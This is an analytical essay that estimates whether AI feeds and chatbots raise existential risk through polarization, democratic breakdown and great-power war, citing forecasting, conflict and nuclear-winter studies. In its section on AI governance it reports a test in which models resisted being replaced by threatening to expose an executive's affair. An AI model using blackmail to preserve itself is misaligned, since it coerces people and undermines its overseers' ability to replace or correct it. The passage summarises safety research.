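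Suppose the overall chance of democratic breakdown in the United States by 2046 is 10 percent. This figure is a judgement, and someone who thinks the courts are already losing their ability to constrain the government would choose a higher one. If breakdown is 1.25 times as likely under high polarization as under low polarization, the chances are about 11 and 9 percent, a risk difference of 2 percentage points. If it is three times as likely, they are 15 and 5 percent, a difference of 10 points. The American experiments support the smaller difference, and the comparisons of countries suggest something between the two, before adjusting for reverse causation and common causes. Polarization could also protect democracy by uniting its defenders, as in Gessler and Wunsch's account of Hungary.

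A defensible 90 percent range for the risk difference is −2 to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2 and about a 75 percent chance that the effect is harmful. The invented example used 3 percentage points. Someone who trusts the experiments more than the country comparisons could reasonably put the median near zero. They could not reasonably put the upper end there, because no experiment has tested how voters and politicians respond to each other over a decade.

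High polarization might increase deaths from violence by 20 percent, with a range from a 10 percent decrease to a doubling. AI feeds and chatbots, which add one point of polarization in the central estimate, would then increase deaths by about 1 percent. Feeds could easily add more by influencing attackers directly, perhaps anywhere from nothing to 20 percent of deaths. The German study is the main reason to take this direct influence seriously, but narrowing the range would require repeating the study in the United States with ranked and unranked feeds.

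## Test the step from domestic conflict to war between states

A theory of what causes wars should help to predict where they will start, so the record of forecasting models is a useful check on this step. The models are good at identifying dangerous places but poor at predicting when violence will begin. Most also concern violence within countries, which is much more common than war between states.

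### What conflict forecasters can predict

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, built one of the best-known models of domestic instability. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) compared 117 cases in which a stable country became unstable with 351 in which a country in the same region stayed stable. It counted civil wars, genocides, state collapses and sudden losses of democracy as instability. The model used four facts about each country, observed two years in advance: regime type, infant mortality, wars in neighbouring countries, and official discrimination against a minority. It classified over 80 percent of cases correctly.

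Regime type mattered most. The least stable type was a partial democracy with "factionalism", meaning polarized and uncompromising competition between blocs. Its odds of instability were about 37 times those of a full autocracy (95 percent interval 13.5 to 101). The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the factionalism score partly reflects violence, such as intimidation of voters, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest, and the result hardly changed.

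This supports the running example less strongly than it appears to, because the model has no category for a full democracy with factionalism and so can't show what polarization does to a country whose elections and institutions still work. An odds ratio also doesn't give the risk difference, which depends on the baseline risk. Multiplying the odds by 37 raises an autocracy's annual chance of instability to 3.6 percent if it starts at 0.1 percent, and to about 16 percent if it starts at 0.5 percent.

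The team also tested the model on almost every country from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data for each forecast. Of the 21 cases of instability, 18 occurred in countries that the model had ranked in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth also included 233 country-years in which a country stayed stable, so

P(instability | warning) = 18/(18 + 233) ≈ 7%

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that the model's accuracy peaked in that same decade and has declined since. The paper concluded that the causes of instability change over time, which is a problem for a chain that runs to the middle of the century.

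Statistical significance is a poor guide to predictive power. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) showed this for the variables in two of the most influential models of civil war. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used one leading model, fitted to data up to 1999, to forecast the next ten years, in which 33 civil wars began. With a warning threshold of 50 percent probability, the model predicted two of the 33 and raised no false alarms. With a threshold of 10 percent, it predicted 15 and raised 256 false alarms.

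A proposed cause can be real and still predict poorly, because most countries exposed to it may stay at peace, as with drought and civil war. But if it predicts poorly, nobody has confirmed the size of its effect by forecasting with it.

Newer systems have the same difficulty. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Oslo and Uppsala, forecasts deaths in armed conflict month by month. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that VIEWS forecasts from 2015 to 2017 scored 0.95 out of 1 on how reliably they ranked places with conflict above places without it. They scored only 0.28 on average precision, which is roughly the share of warnings that proved right. The scores can differ this much because peaceful places vastly outnumber violent ones, so false alarms in even a small share of peaceful places can outnumber the correct warnings.

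These systems mostly detect that violence continues where it has already begun. When the VIEWS team ran a competition to predict changes in the number of deaths, a forecast of no change beat most entries on common measures, as Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*. Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* that combining all the entries gave a better forecast than the average entry. In the next contest, the organizers' own benchmark was still ahead of every submitted model in February 2025, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

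Political information adds little to conflict forecasts. The model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) uses only the location and timing of past violence, yet it had better average precision than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used data on economies and political institutions. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) suggest that such data add little partly because they change too slowly to indicate when a conflict will start. They also point out that very similar conditions can lead to very different outcomes.

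### Too few cases of great-power war

Civil wars are common compared with great-power wars. Suppose that democratic breakdown in a great power raises the chance of great-power war from 10 to 20 percent, as in the invented example. The number of cases needed in each group, with and without a breakdown, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference is

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

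Democracy has failed in only a few great powers. Elected governments gave way to authoritarian rule in France in 1851, in Italy in the 1920s, and in Japan and Germany in the early 1930s. All four countries fought another great power within 20 years. That record is worrying, but three of the four ended up in the same world war, and the Depression helped undermine democracy in both Germany and Japan. Great powers also fought each other often then, and none of them had nuclear weapons. In Russia, where a weak democracy failed in the 2000s, the government has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine but has not fought another great power.

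Researchers therefore tend to study lesser disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. These are common enough to analyze statistically, but few turn into wars between great powers, so using them adds another uncertain estimate to the chain.

### Starting a war to distract the public

The most familiar mechanism is diversionary war, in which a leader in trouble at home starts a conflict abroad to unite the public. *The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel, 2010) describes the statistical evidence as mixed and often contradictory. It also examines two cases that should suit the theory well, Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, and finds little support even there.

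The statistics may conflict because the relationship between unrest and conflict isn't a straight line. Zhang's *Domestic Turmoil and Diversionary Hypothesis* studied disputes mainly in the Western Hemisphere between 1962 and 2001 and found that countries with moderate unrest were the most likely to start a militarized conflict. Governments facing severe unrest may need their soldiers at home. If so, the same increase in unrest could make war more likely in one country and less likely in another.

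Public opinion in China provides little support for the theory. Alkon and Logan (2025), in *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, surveyed Chinese citizens using material about the coronavirus and an economic slowdown. Across hundreds of versions of the analysis, they found no evidence that discontent at home changed what people wanted from foreign policy. A leader might still start a war in the mistaken belief that it would be popular.

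A leader's motives also depend on how they expect to lose power. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that a leader who expects a coup or a revolution has much to gain from a war and little to lose, and that the reverse is true of a leader who expects to lose an election. They tested this on more than 80 years of conflicts and on the history of Central American leaders. This is probably the best argument that democratic breakdown raises the risk of war, because breakdown makes removal by election less likely and removal by force more likely. However, a Central American president who attacked a neighbour risked far less than an American president would by attacking China.

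Disorder can also spread across borders when no government is trying to divert attention from it. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz (2008) found that states with civil wars are substantially more likely to get into militarized disputes with other states. Most of these disputes are about the civil war itself, for example because a neighbour intervenes or the fighting spills over a border. The scattered attacks now occurring in the United States are far from a civil war, and the country's nuclear weapons would deter most governments from intervening in one.

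### Threats and promises that nobody believes

Polarization could also cause a war that neither side wants. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when both would save the costs of war by settling. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. Both prefer a deal that gives A a share x if

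p − a < x < p + b

If p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.2, any share between 0.4 and 0.8 is better for both states than war. Fearon argues that they might still fight mainly because each side has reason to bluff about its strength and resolve, or because neither can guarantee that it will keep the bargain later.

Suppose A is the United States and its rival thinks a divided public would raise America's costs to 0.5. The rival will expect the United States to accept any share above 0.1. It might then offer 0.2, and the United States would fight because its true minimum is 0.4. But if the rival is right about the costs, the United States will accept 0.2 without a war. Polarization therefore makes war more likely through this mechanism only if rivals overestimate how much it weakens American resolve.

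Rachel Myrick's book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) examines three advantages that scholars attribute to democracies, which New Books Network lists as stable foreign policy, credible signals to adversaries and lasting commitments to allies. According to Duke University's (2025) summary, Myrick argues that polarization undermines these advantages and that the United States is losing "reliability as an ally and credibility as an adversary". A president's threat, for instance, is more credible if the opposition supports it, but a rival learns nothing useful from an opposition that rejects everything the president does.

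A country's promises are less credible when its parties reverse each other's policies. Myrick (2026) discusses new evidence, including relations with Iran, in the interview *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to lift sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, and three years later the Trump administration withdrew from the agreement. A government that expects such reversals has less reason to sign an arms treaty. It may even attack early if it expects the next president to be more hostile, but it has a reason to wait if it expects a friendlier one.

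### Unstable democracies

In 1995 the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued that countries becoming democratic are unusually prone to war, because politicians appeal to nationalism to win support before courts, parties and a free press are strong enough to restrain them. They later narrowed the claim to countries with weak institutions and incomplete transitions to democracy.

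Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson found in 2009 that Mansfield and Snyder's narrower result depended on a few wars around the breakup of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Fravel also thinks the Falklands and Cyprus cases cast doubt on the link between domestic conflict and war. Even if Mansfield and Snyder are right, they studied countries moving towards democracy, while the running example has a long-established democracy moving away from it. Weak institutions might have the same effect there, but their research doesn't show that.

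The "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, is also less relevant than it seems. China and Russia are already autocracies, so the democratic peace does not protect against war between either of them and the United States, and a breakdown of American democracy would not change that.

### False information in a nuclear crisis

A false report could be especially dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers, when leaders may have only minutes to decide. In 1979, data from a training exercise made American warning computers show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked other sensors, found no missiles and called off the alert. In 2016, Pakistan's defence minister reacted to a fabricated story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Neither incident led to fighting.

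AI makes it easier to produce convincing fakes, which could mislead a government into war. But great powers can check a fake video against satellites, radar and direct lines to each other's governments. Most of this danger doesn't depend on polarization, so it belongs on a separate arrow from AI to war. Polarization would add to it if a president distrusted the intelligence agencies and believed a partisan source instead.

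### How polarization restrains leaders

Polarization can also make leaders more cautious. A president who can't expect a war to win support from the other party's voters has less to gain from one. The opposition will publicize failures, and a divided legislature may refuse to authorize the fighting or pay for it.

Most of these restraints need a working democracy, and a president who ignores Congress and the courts can escape them. Polarization could therefore lower the risk of war while democracy survives, but raise it if it helps destroy democracy. A study that averages over both situations might find no effect.

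### How often great powers fight

By the usual lists, great powers have fought each other in about ten wars since 1816. These are the Crimean War, three wars among France, Austria and Prussia, the Russo-Japanese War, the two world wars, two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union, and the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought. There have been none since the Korean armistice of 1953. The chance of another by 2056 depends heavily on how much of this record is relevant:

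| Record | Assumption | Chance of great-power war in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten wars, 1816–2026 | The rate never changed | 76% |
| No wars, 1953–2026 | All rates were equally plausible beforehand | 29% |
| No wars, 1953–2026 | Low rates were more plausible beforehand | 16% |

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has become less likely, and credited trade, democracy and changing attitudes to violence, among other causes. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this claim in 2018 using data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance variation. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist, argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that states have started fewer conflicts since the Cold War ended, but that the wars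 they start are as likely as ever to become enormous.

Clauset and Braumoeller studied wars in general, but the case for a decline is stronger for wars between great powers. At the rate before 1953, the chance of going 73 years without such a war would be only about one in 200. This figure overstates the evidence, because the gap starts right after a war, great-power wars used to come in clusters, and there are fewer great powers now. But nuclear weapons also give these states a specific reason to avoid fighting each other, so it would be a mistake to assume that the nineteenth-century rate still applies.

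Recent forecasts don't settle whether domestic conflict leads to war between states. In an Atlantic Council survey published in February 2025, about 40 percent of the strategists who answered expected a world war within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not a 40 percent probability of one. The VIEWS forecast for 2026, described in PRIO (2025), is more systematic, but it covers the coming year's deaths in conflicts such as the one in Sudan. The VIEWS training data that Mittermaier and colleagues used begin in 1990, so they include no war between great powers.

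### How much breakdown adds

A reasonable estimate of the chance of a great-power war by 2056 if American democracy survives is about 15 percent, though anything from 5 to 35 percent is defensible. Most of the mechanisms would multiply this base rate. If breakdown makes war 1.2 times as likely, it adds 3 percentage points to a risk of 15 percent but only 1 point to a risk of 5 percent.

A defensible 90 percent range for the effect of breakdown on the risk of great-power war is −4 to 12 percentage points, with a median of 2. An increase of 12 points would nearly double the risk, which might happen if a president who feared a coup no longer had to answer to Congress. The risk might instead fall if the government needed its army at home or made deals with other autocrats. There is about a 70 percent chance that breakdown raises the risk, so the direction of the effect is not established. The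 invented example used 10 percentage points, which is near the top of the range. There is no good evidence that political violence alone, at anything like the present American level, affects the risk of great-power war.

Polarization's direct effect on war, without a breakdown, is even less certain. Moving from low to high polarization might add half a percentage point to the risk of war, with a range from −2 to 4 points and about a 60 percent chance that it raises the risk. All these figures are judgements, because no study measures either effect. But the direct effect could easily be larger than the effect through breakdown. If high polarization raises the chance of breakdown by 2 percentage points and breakdown raises the chance of war by 2 points, the effect through breakdown is only 0.04 points, less than a tenth of the central estimate for the direct effect.

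## Estimate the last step, to existential catastrophe

No past war has caused an existential catastrophe, and none has been a large war between two countries with big nuclear arsenals, so we can't estimate a rate for this step from past wars. Analysts have instead split the step into smaller ones, modelled particular dangers such as nuclear winter, and asked forecasters for the probability of the whole step.

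### A model of the paths from war to catastrophe

*Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, by Stephen Clare (2022), is the fullest attempt to split the step. Clare has no academic background in international relations but spoke to about 20 experts. His best guess was a 35 percent chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war.

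The Second World War killed about 75 million people, or 3 percent of everyone alive, and the world's population soon recovered. A war would have to be about 30 times as severe to kill everybody. Clare thinks such a war would probably take weapons that don't exist yet, which account for over 99 percent of the risk in his model.

He estimated that path twice, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without one. The table below uses 60 percent for what he calls a better than even chance that somebody develops such weapons, and the midpoints of his other ranges:

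| Event | No great-power war | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody develops the new weapons | 60% | 60% |
| A country deploys them | 17.5% (5 to 30%) | 50% (30 to 70%) |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 7.6% (0.1 to 15%) | 12.8% (0.5 to 25%) |
| All three | 0.8% | 3.8% |

A war raises the risk by 3 percentage points, the difference between the columns. With a 35 percent chance of war, the average risk is about 1.9 percent, which is within Clare's range of 1 to 2 percent. But 0.8 points of that would remain if great-power war were impossible, so war accounts for only about 1.1 points.

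Midpoints are also a pessimistic choice for such wide ranges. The midpoint of the range from 0.1 to 15 percent is 7.6 percent, while the geometric mean is 1.2 percent. Using geometric means throughout lowers the estimated effect of a war to 0.9 percentage points.

The other paths add little, because each has at least one very unlikely link. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez had estimated an 11 percent chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare lowered this to about 5 percent because scientists dispute the research behind it, and even a severe winter might not be an existential catastrophe. A victorious power might also impose its values on the world forever. Clare gives a 1 percent chance that a war leads to a global totalitarian takeover and a 1 percent chance that the takeover is permanent, so the chance of both is one in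 10,000. He gives the same chance that a second disaster destroys a world weakened by war.

For the future weapons, Clare relies partly on what the historian Ian Morris calls a guesstimate, that the military power of Western countries grew 50-fold during the 20th century. Clare finds it hard to imagine what the new weapons would be, but points out that a researcher in the 1930s might not have foreseen the atomic bomb either. This is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it doesn't favour any particular number.

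Several of the academics Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They said it left out feedback, since a new weapon can raise or lower the tension between countries. They also said it left out some important actors, such as rogue states that build weapons of mass destruction and small countries whose quarrels draw in large ones, as happened in the Balkans before 1914. Clare accepts that the model doesn't capture all the dynamics. He left out the other actors mainly for practical reasons, but also because he thinks most of the risk comes from direct dealings between great powers. He says many of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing his main conclusions, because the paths differ so much in size.

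That defence supports the ranking of the paths but not the total. If the new weapons were ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, they would still be the largest path, but the effect of a war would fall from 3 percentage points to 0.3. The total matches Ord's estimate for great-power war, but this is weak confirmation because Clare knew Ord's figure.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons already exist, so researchers can study this path in more detail. A nuclear winter would start with fires in bombed cities. If the fires lifted enough soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, the soot would block sunlight for years and crops would fail.

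*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review of the science requested by the US Congress, follows a causal chain from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to the effects on society. It considers four scenarios, the largest involving 2,000 warheads, though the committee did no modelling of its own. It concludes that the uncertainties compound along the chain and that nobody can yet give precise outcomes for any scenario.

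Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross (2025) shows in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe effects, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend not to. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting their interests. Some forecasters quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* worry instead that most research on nuclear winter comes from people who have campaigned for arms control. Even if both suspicions are right, estimating the soot still requires knowing how a modern city would burn.

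Jehn (2026) writes in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that estimates of how much would burn range from amounts that would rule out nuclear winter to amounts that would guarantee it. Jehn adds that a few researchers have done most of the climate work, often with the same data. Other groups have now simulated small wars. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a study that used a British climate model and found that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with effects lasting about six years. These simulations make the climate step more credible, but they don't settle how much soot the fires would produce.

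The worst estimates assume that a war between the United States and Russia sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, estimate that the resulting famine would kill about 6 billion people. PreventionWeb's *Simulating the unthinkable* reports a simulation in which the same amount of soot cut the world's corn harvest by 80 percent, compared with 7 percent after a regional war.

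The figure of 6 billion assumes that international trade stops and that each country gives full rations to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Jehn cites other research in which continued trade and rapid adaptation, with foods such as seaweed, prevent many or all of these deaths. Jehn wrote with the help of an organization that promotes such foods, and admits that nobody has a clear plan for keeping trade going after a nuclear war. Robock and colleagues also leave out the loss of fertilizer, transport and social order, which would make the famine worse.

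A nuclear war that killed 6 billion people would still leave about 2 billion alive. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Damage to the ozone layer adds little to this risk. For a regional war, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. Whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe therefore depends mostly on what the survivors do.

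### Would the survivors recover?

Clare expects civilization to recover within decades or centuries. Europe rebuilt within a few years of 1945, and one study found that the parts of Vietnam the United States bombed most heavily were no poorer than the rest 27 years after the war. New Zealand alone has 5 million people, many more than humanity had in its early history. But Europe and Vietnam could trade with countries that had escaped the fighting, so they are weak evidence about recovery from a global collapse. *No Place to Hide?* also describes a blackout across a continent or more, which would stop most industry and make food harder to grow, store and transport.

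A commenter on Clare's post objected to his use of Rodriguez's research, which found that even 800,000 survivors would be very unlikely to die out but considered only fairly direct routes to extinction. The commenter worried more about a civilization that recovers its technology but not its politics or morals, and then handles the next dangerous invention badly. Clare conceded that he had assumed the most important decisions would not be made until civilization had recovered. If AI research continued after a war but the institutions that supervise it did not, the risk on this path could be far higher than one in 10,000.

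### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about such risks in a 2022 tournament. These are the median answers of the superforecasters and the nuclear experts:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.074% | 0.55% |
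| Second row as a share of the first | 2% | 7% |

The last row is a rough estimate, because the ratio of two medians may not match any individual's view. Still, it suggests that most forecasters expect humanity to survive even a nuclear war that kills 800 million people. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of two for the catastrophe but by a factor of more than seven for extinction, possibly because the groups disagree about nuclear winter. Only 13 nuclear experts answered, and the forecasters disagreed about which base rate to start from. The most common choice was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years.

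If all the nuclear extinction risk comes from great-power war, and the chance of such a war is Clare's 35 percent, these answers imply that a war adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction by the superforecasters' figures and 1.6 by the experts'. Both increases are well above the contribution of nuclear winter in Clare's model, although they leave out collapses short of extinction.

For a newer study, Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the medians as 5 percent for the experts and 1 percent for the superforecasters. Ten million people is about one in 800 of the world's population, so we would learn little about extinction even from an exact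 answer.

Past accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that now have answers. Forecasters who were more accurate on these questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

A defensible estimate is that a great-power war would add 0 to 6 percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 (90 percent range), with a median of 1. The upper end allows for future weapons as dangerous as Clare's midpoints imply and for a recovery that goes badly. The lower end allows for a war that ends quickly, or one that frightens governments into controlling dangerous technologies. The effect is about 95 percent likely to be harmful. The invented example's 2 percentage points is well within this range. Better research on urban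 fires would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from nuclear winter.

### When polarization weakens the response to a crisis

A divided country's poor response to a pandemic could lead to catastrophe without a war, if it allowed a containable disease to become one that humanity couldn't survive.

Covid-19 provides unusually good data on part of this route. In a 2023 study, Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched about 538,000 deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations. Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates, meaning how far deaths rose above normal, until the spring of 2021. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans, and the gap was concentrated in counties where fewer people were vaccinated.

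The timing suggests that partisan attitudes to vaccines led to deaths. But the study compares two parties within one polarized country, so it can't show how many people would have died in a less polarized one. Republican voters may also have followed politicians and broadcasters who doubted the vaccines, whatever they felt about Democrats.

A 2022 study in *The Lancet* compared 177 countries and found fewer infections where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. Official pandemic-preparedness scores predicted very little. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people to at least the Danish level everywhere would have prevented about 40 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent. The true effects are probably smaller, because high-trust countries differ in many other ways. Trust in strangers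 also differs from the gap in party ratings.

The evidence does not cover the next step, from a bad pandemic response to existential catastrophe. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about one person in 500. Even if a worse response had doubled that number, the COVID-19 pandemic would have been far from an existential catastrophe. An engineered disease could be far deadlier, but other countries could close their borders even if the United States responded badly. Clare suggests that the pandemic might have been worse if every country had adopted policies like those of the United States. Despite polarization, the American government also helped companies develop vaccines in less than a year.

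Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over the next century. Suppose that high polarization in the United States increases that risk by a fiftieth. AI feeds and chatbots raise the chance of high polarization by about 4 percentage points in the central estimate, so through this route they would add

0.04 × (1/50) × (1/30) ≈ 27 in a million

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered disease at about one in 10,000. With their figure, the contribution is less than 0.1 in a million.

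### When division weakens the governance of AI

Present harms could also lead to catastrophe through advanced AI itself. On this route, rivalry between countries and division within them keep governments from agreeing on rules for powerful systems. A later system then escapes control, or someone uses it to kill vast numbers of people.

This route affects a risk that many experts consider large. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI will kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2 percent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. If competition between countries raised the chance of rapid progress by 5 percentage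 points, and the speed of progress caused the whole difference between the two forecasts, that competition would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk. But most of that increase would result from rivalry between countries, not from feeds or chatbots.

Estimates of existential risk from AI differ much more. In a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps were useful for prediction. Their caution is reasonable, but superforecasters have also underestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of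 reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that standard by 2025. This is a reason to give the sceptics' low figure less weight, although underestimating what AI can do is different from underestimating its dangers.

The behaviour of existing systems gives some support to the worried group. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers managed email for a fictional company. When an executive planned to replace them, many threatened to reveal the executive's affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 percent of runs in one version of the test. The testers designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so the 96 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. In 2026 some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence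 that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to restrict.

There is much less evidence that polarization weakens the rules. American policy has been unstable. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. But disagreements about AI often cut across the parties. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A polarized country can also still act quickly, as the government did on June 12, 2026, when it suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The experts in the 2026 survey gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

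Present harms might even lead to better governance. Some of the forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. In one precedent, birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide prompted Congress to tighten drug regulation in 1962.

Suppose, nevertheless, that high polarization raises the existential risk from AI by a twenty-fifth by delaying safety laws in Congress. Feeds and chatbots would then add 320 in a million to that risk (0.04 × 1/25 × 0.20) if we use the worried group's estimate of it, and about 2 in a million if we use the sceptics' estimate.

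### How the routes compare

| Route | Steps after polarization | Best evidence | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown and war | 3 | Comparisons of many countries | From war to catastrophe |
| Response to a crisis | 2 | Infections and deaths from Covid-19 | From a bad response to a permanent loss |
| Governance of AI | 2 | Expert forecasts and tests of AI systems | From polarization to weaker rules |

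Each step usually passes on only a fraction of the change it receives, so a shorter route tends to pass on more of the original change. The route through AI governance probably adds the most risk, because it is short and affects what may be the largest existential risk. The crisis route has the best data, but they come from a disease that killed far too few people to test that route's last step.

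Counting steps can mislead, though, because one step may contain several others. The step "weak rules lead to catastrophe" includes building a dangerous system, losing control of it and failing to stop it in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk from AI into four probabilities and reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked experts to estimate any of them.

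## Work one chain through with numbers

The table gives a range for each of the four steps from AI feeds and chatbots to existential catastrophe, expressed as a change in probability in percentage points. The true value has an estimated 90 percent chance of falling between the low and high values. (J) marks every number that rests mainly on judgement.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Chance harmful | Evidence | Quality |
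|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI feeds and chatbots to high polarization | −4 (J) | 4 (partly J) | 19 (J) | 80% (J) | Randomized experiments on people's feeds | Good for individuals, poor for a whole country |
| From high polarization to democratic breakdown | −2 (J) | 2 (J) | 10 (J) | 75% (J) | Survey experiments and comparisons of countries | Fair, but the two kinds of evidence disagree |
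| From breakdown to great-power war | −4 (J) | 2 (J) | 12 (J) | 70% (J) | Theory, lesser disputes between states, a few historical cases | Poor |
| From great-power war to existential catastrophe | 0 (J) | 1 (J) | 6 (J) | 95% (J) | Models of weapons and famine, forecasters' estimates | Very poor |

Only the 4 in the first row has much measurement behind it, and even that depends on an assumption. The experiments measured about 1 point on the party thermometer, and converting that to 4 percentage points required an assumed forecast of polarization. The table leaves out political violence because we lack good evidence that it affects great-power war. Stray and colleagues also detected no change in support for partisan violence when their new rankings narrowed the gap in party ratings.

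Two recent studies bear on the 20 percent chance that the first step is protective. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 Americans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. Participants rated that party 4.3 points more warmly afterwards, but in a later experiment with Democrats, most of the effect disappeared within a week. Few people ask a chatbot to play their opponents, so ordinary use matters more. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that the involvement of language models in online political discussions was associated with more ideological polarization but less hostility between the parties. Both results fit the 20 percent estimate, though someone who expects chatbots to replace feeds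 could reasonably put it higher.

### A sceptic, a proponent and a central estimate

Multiplying the central values gives

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00000016

or 0.16 in a million. The invented example gave 3 in a million, about 19 times as much, mostly because it assumed that a breakdown raises the chance of war by 10 percentage points instead of 2.

A sceptic and a proponent could each defend very different numbers. These are again in percentage points, and all of them rest at least partly on judgement:

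| Step | Sceptic (J) | Central (J) | Proponent (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI to high polarization | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| From high polarization to breakdown | 0.15 | 2 | 10 |
| From breakdown to war | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| From war to catastrophe | 0.1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Contribution, in a million | 0.00015 | 0.16 | 100 |

For the first step, the sceptic relies on the experiment on X. Gauthier and colleagues combined partisanship and affective polarization in one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index by −0.004 standard deviations, and switching it off moved it by 0.002. The p-values imply 95 percent intervals of roughly 0.03 standard deviations to either side, or a little under 1 point. These intervals are much narrower than those for the other attitudes in the experiment, but the index also includes party loyalty, so it isn't a clean measure of the gap. The sceptic allows for an effect of a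 quarter of a point, which changes the chance of high polarization by about 1 percentage point.

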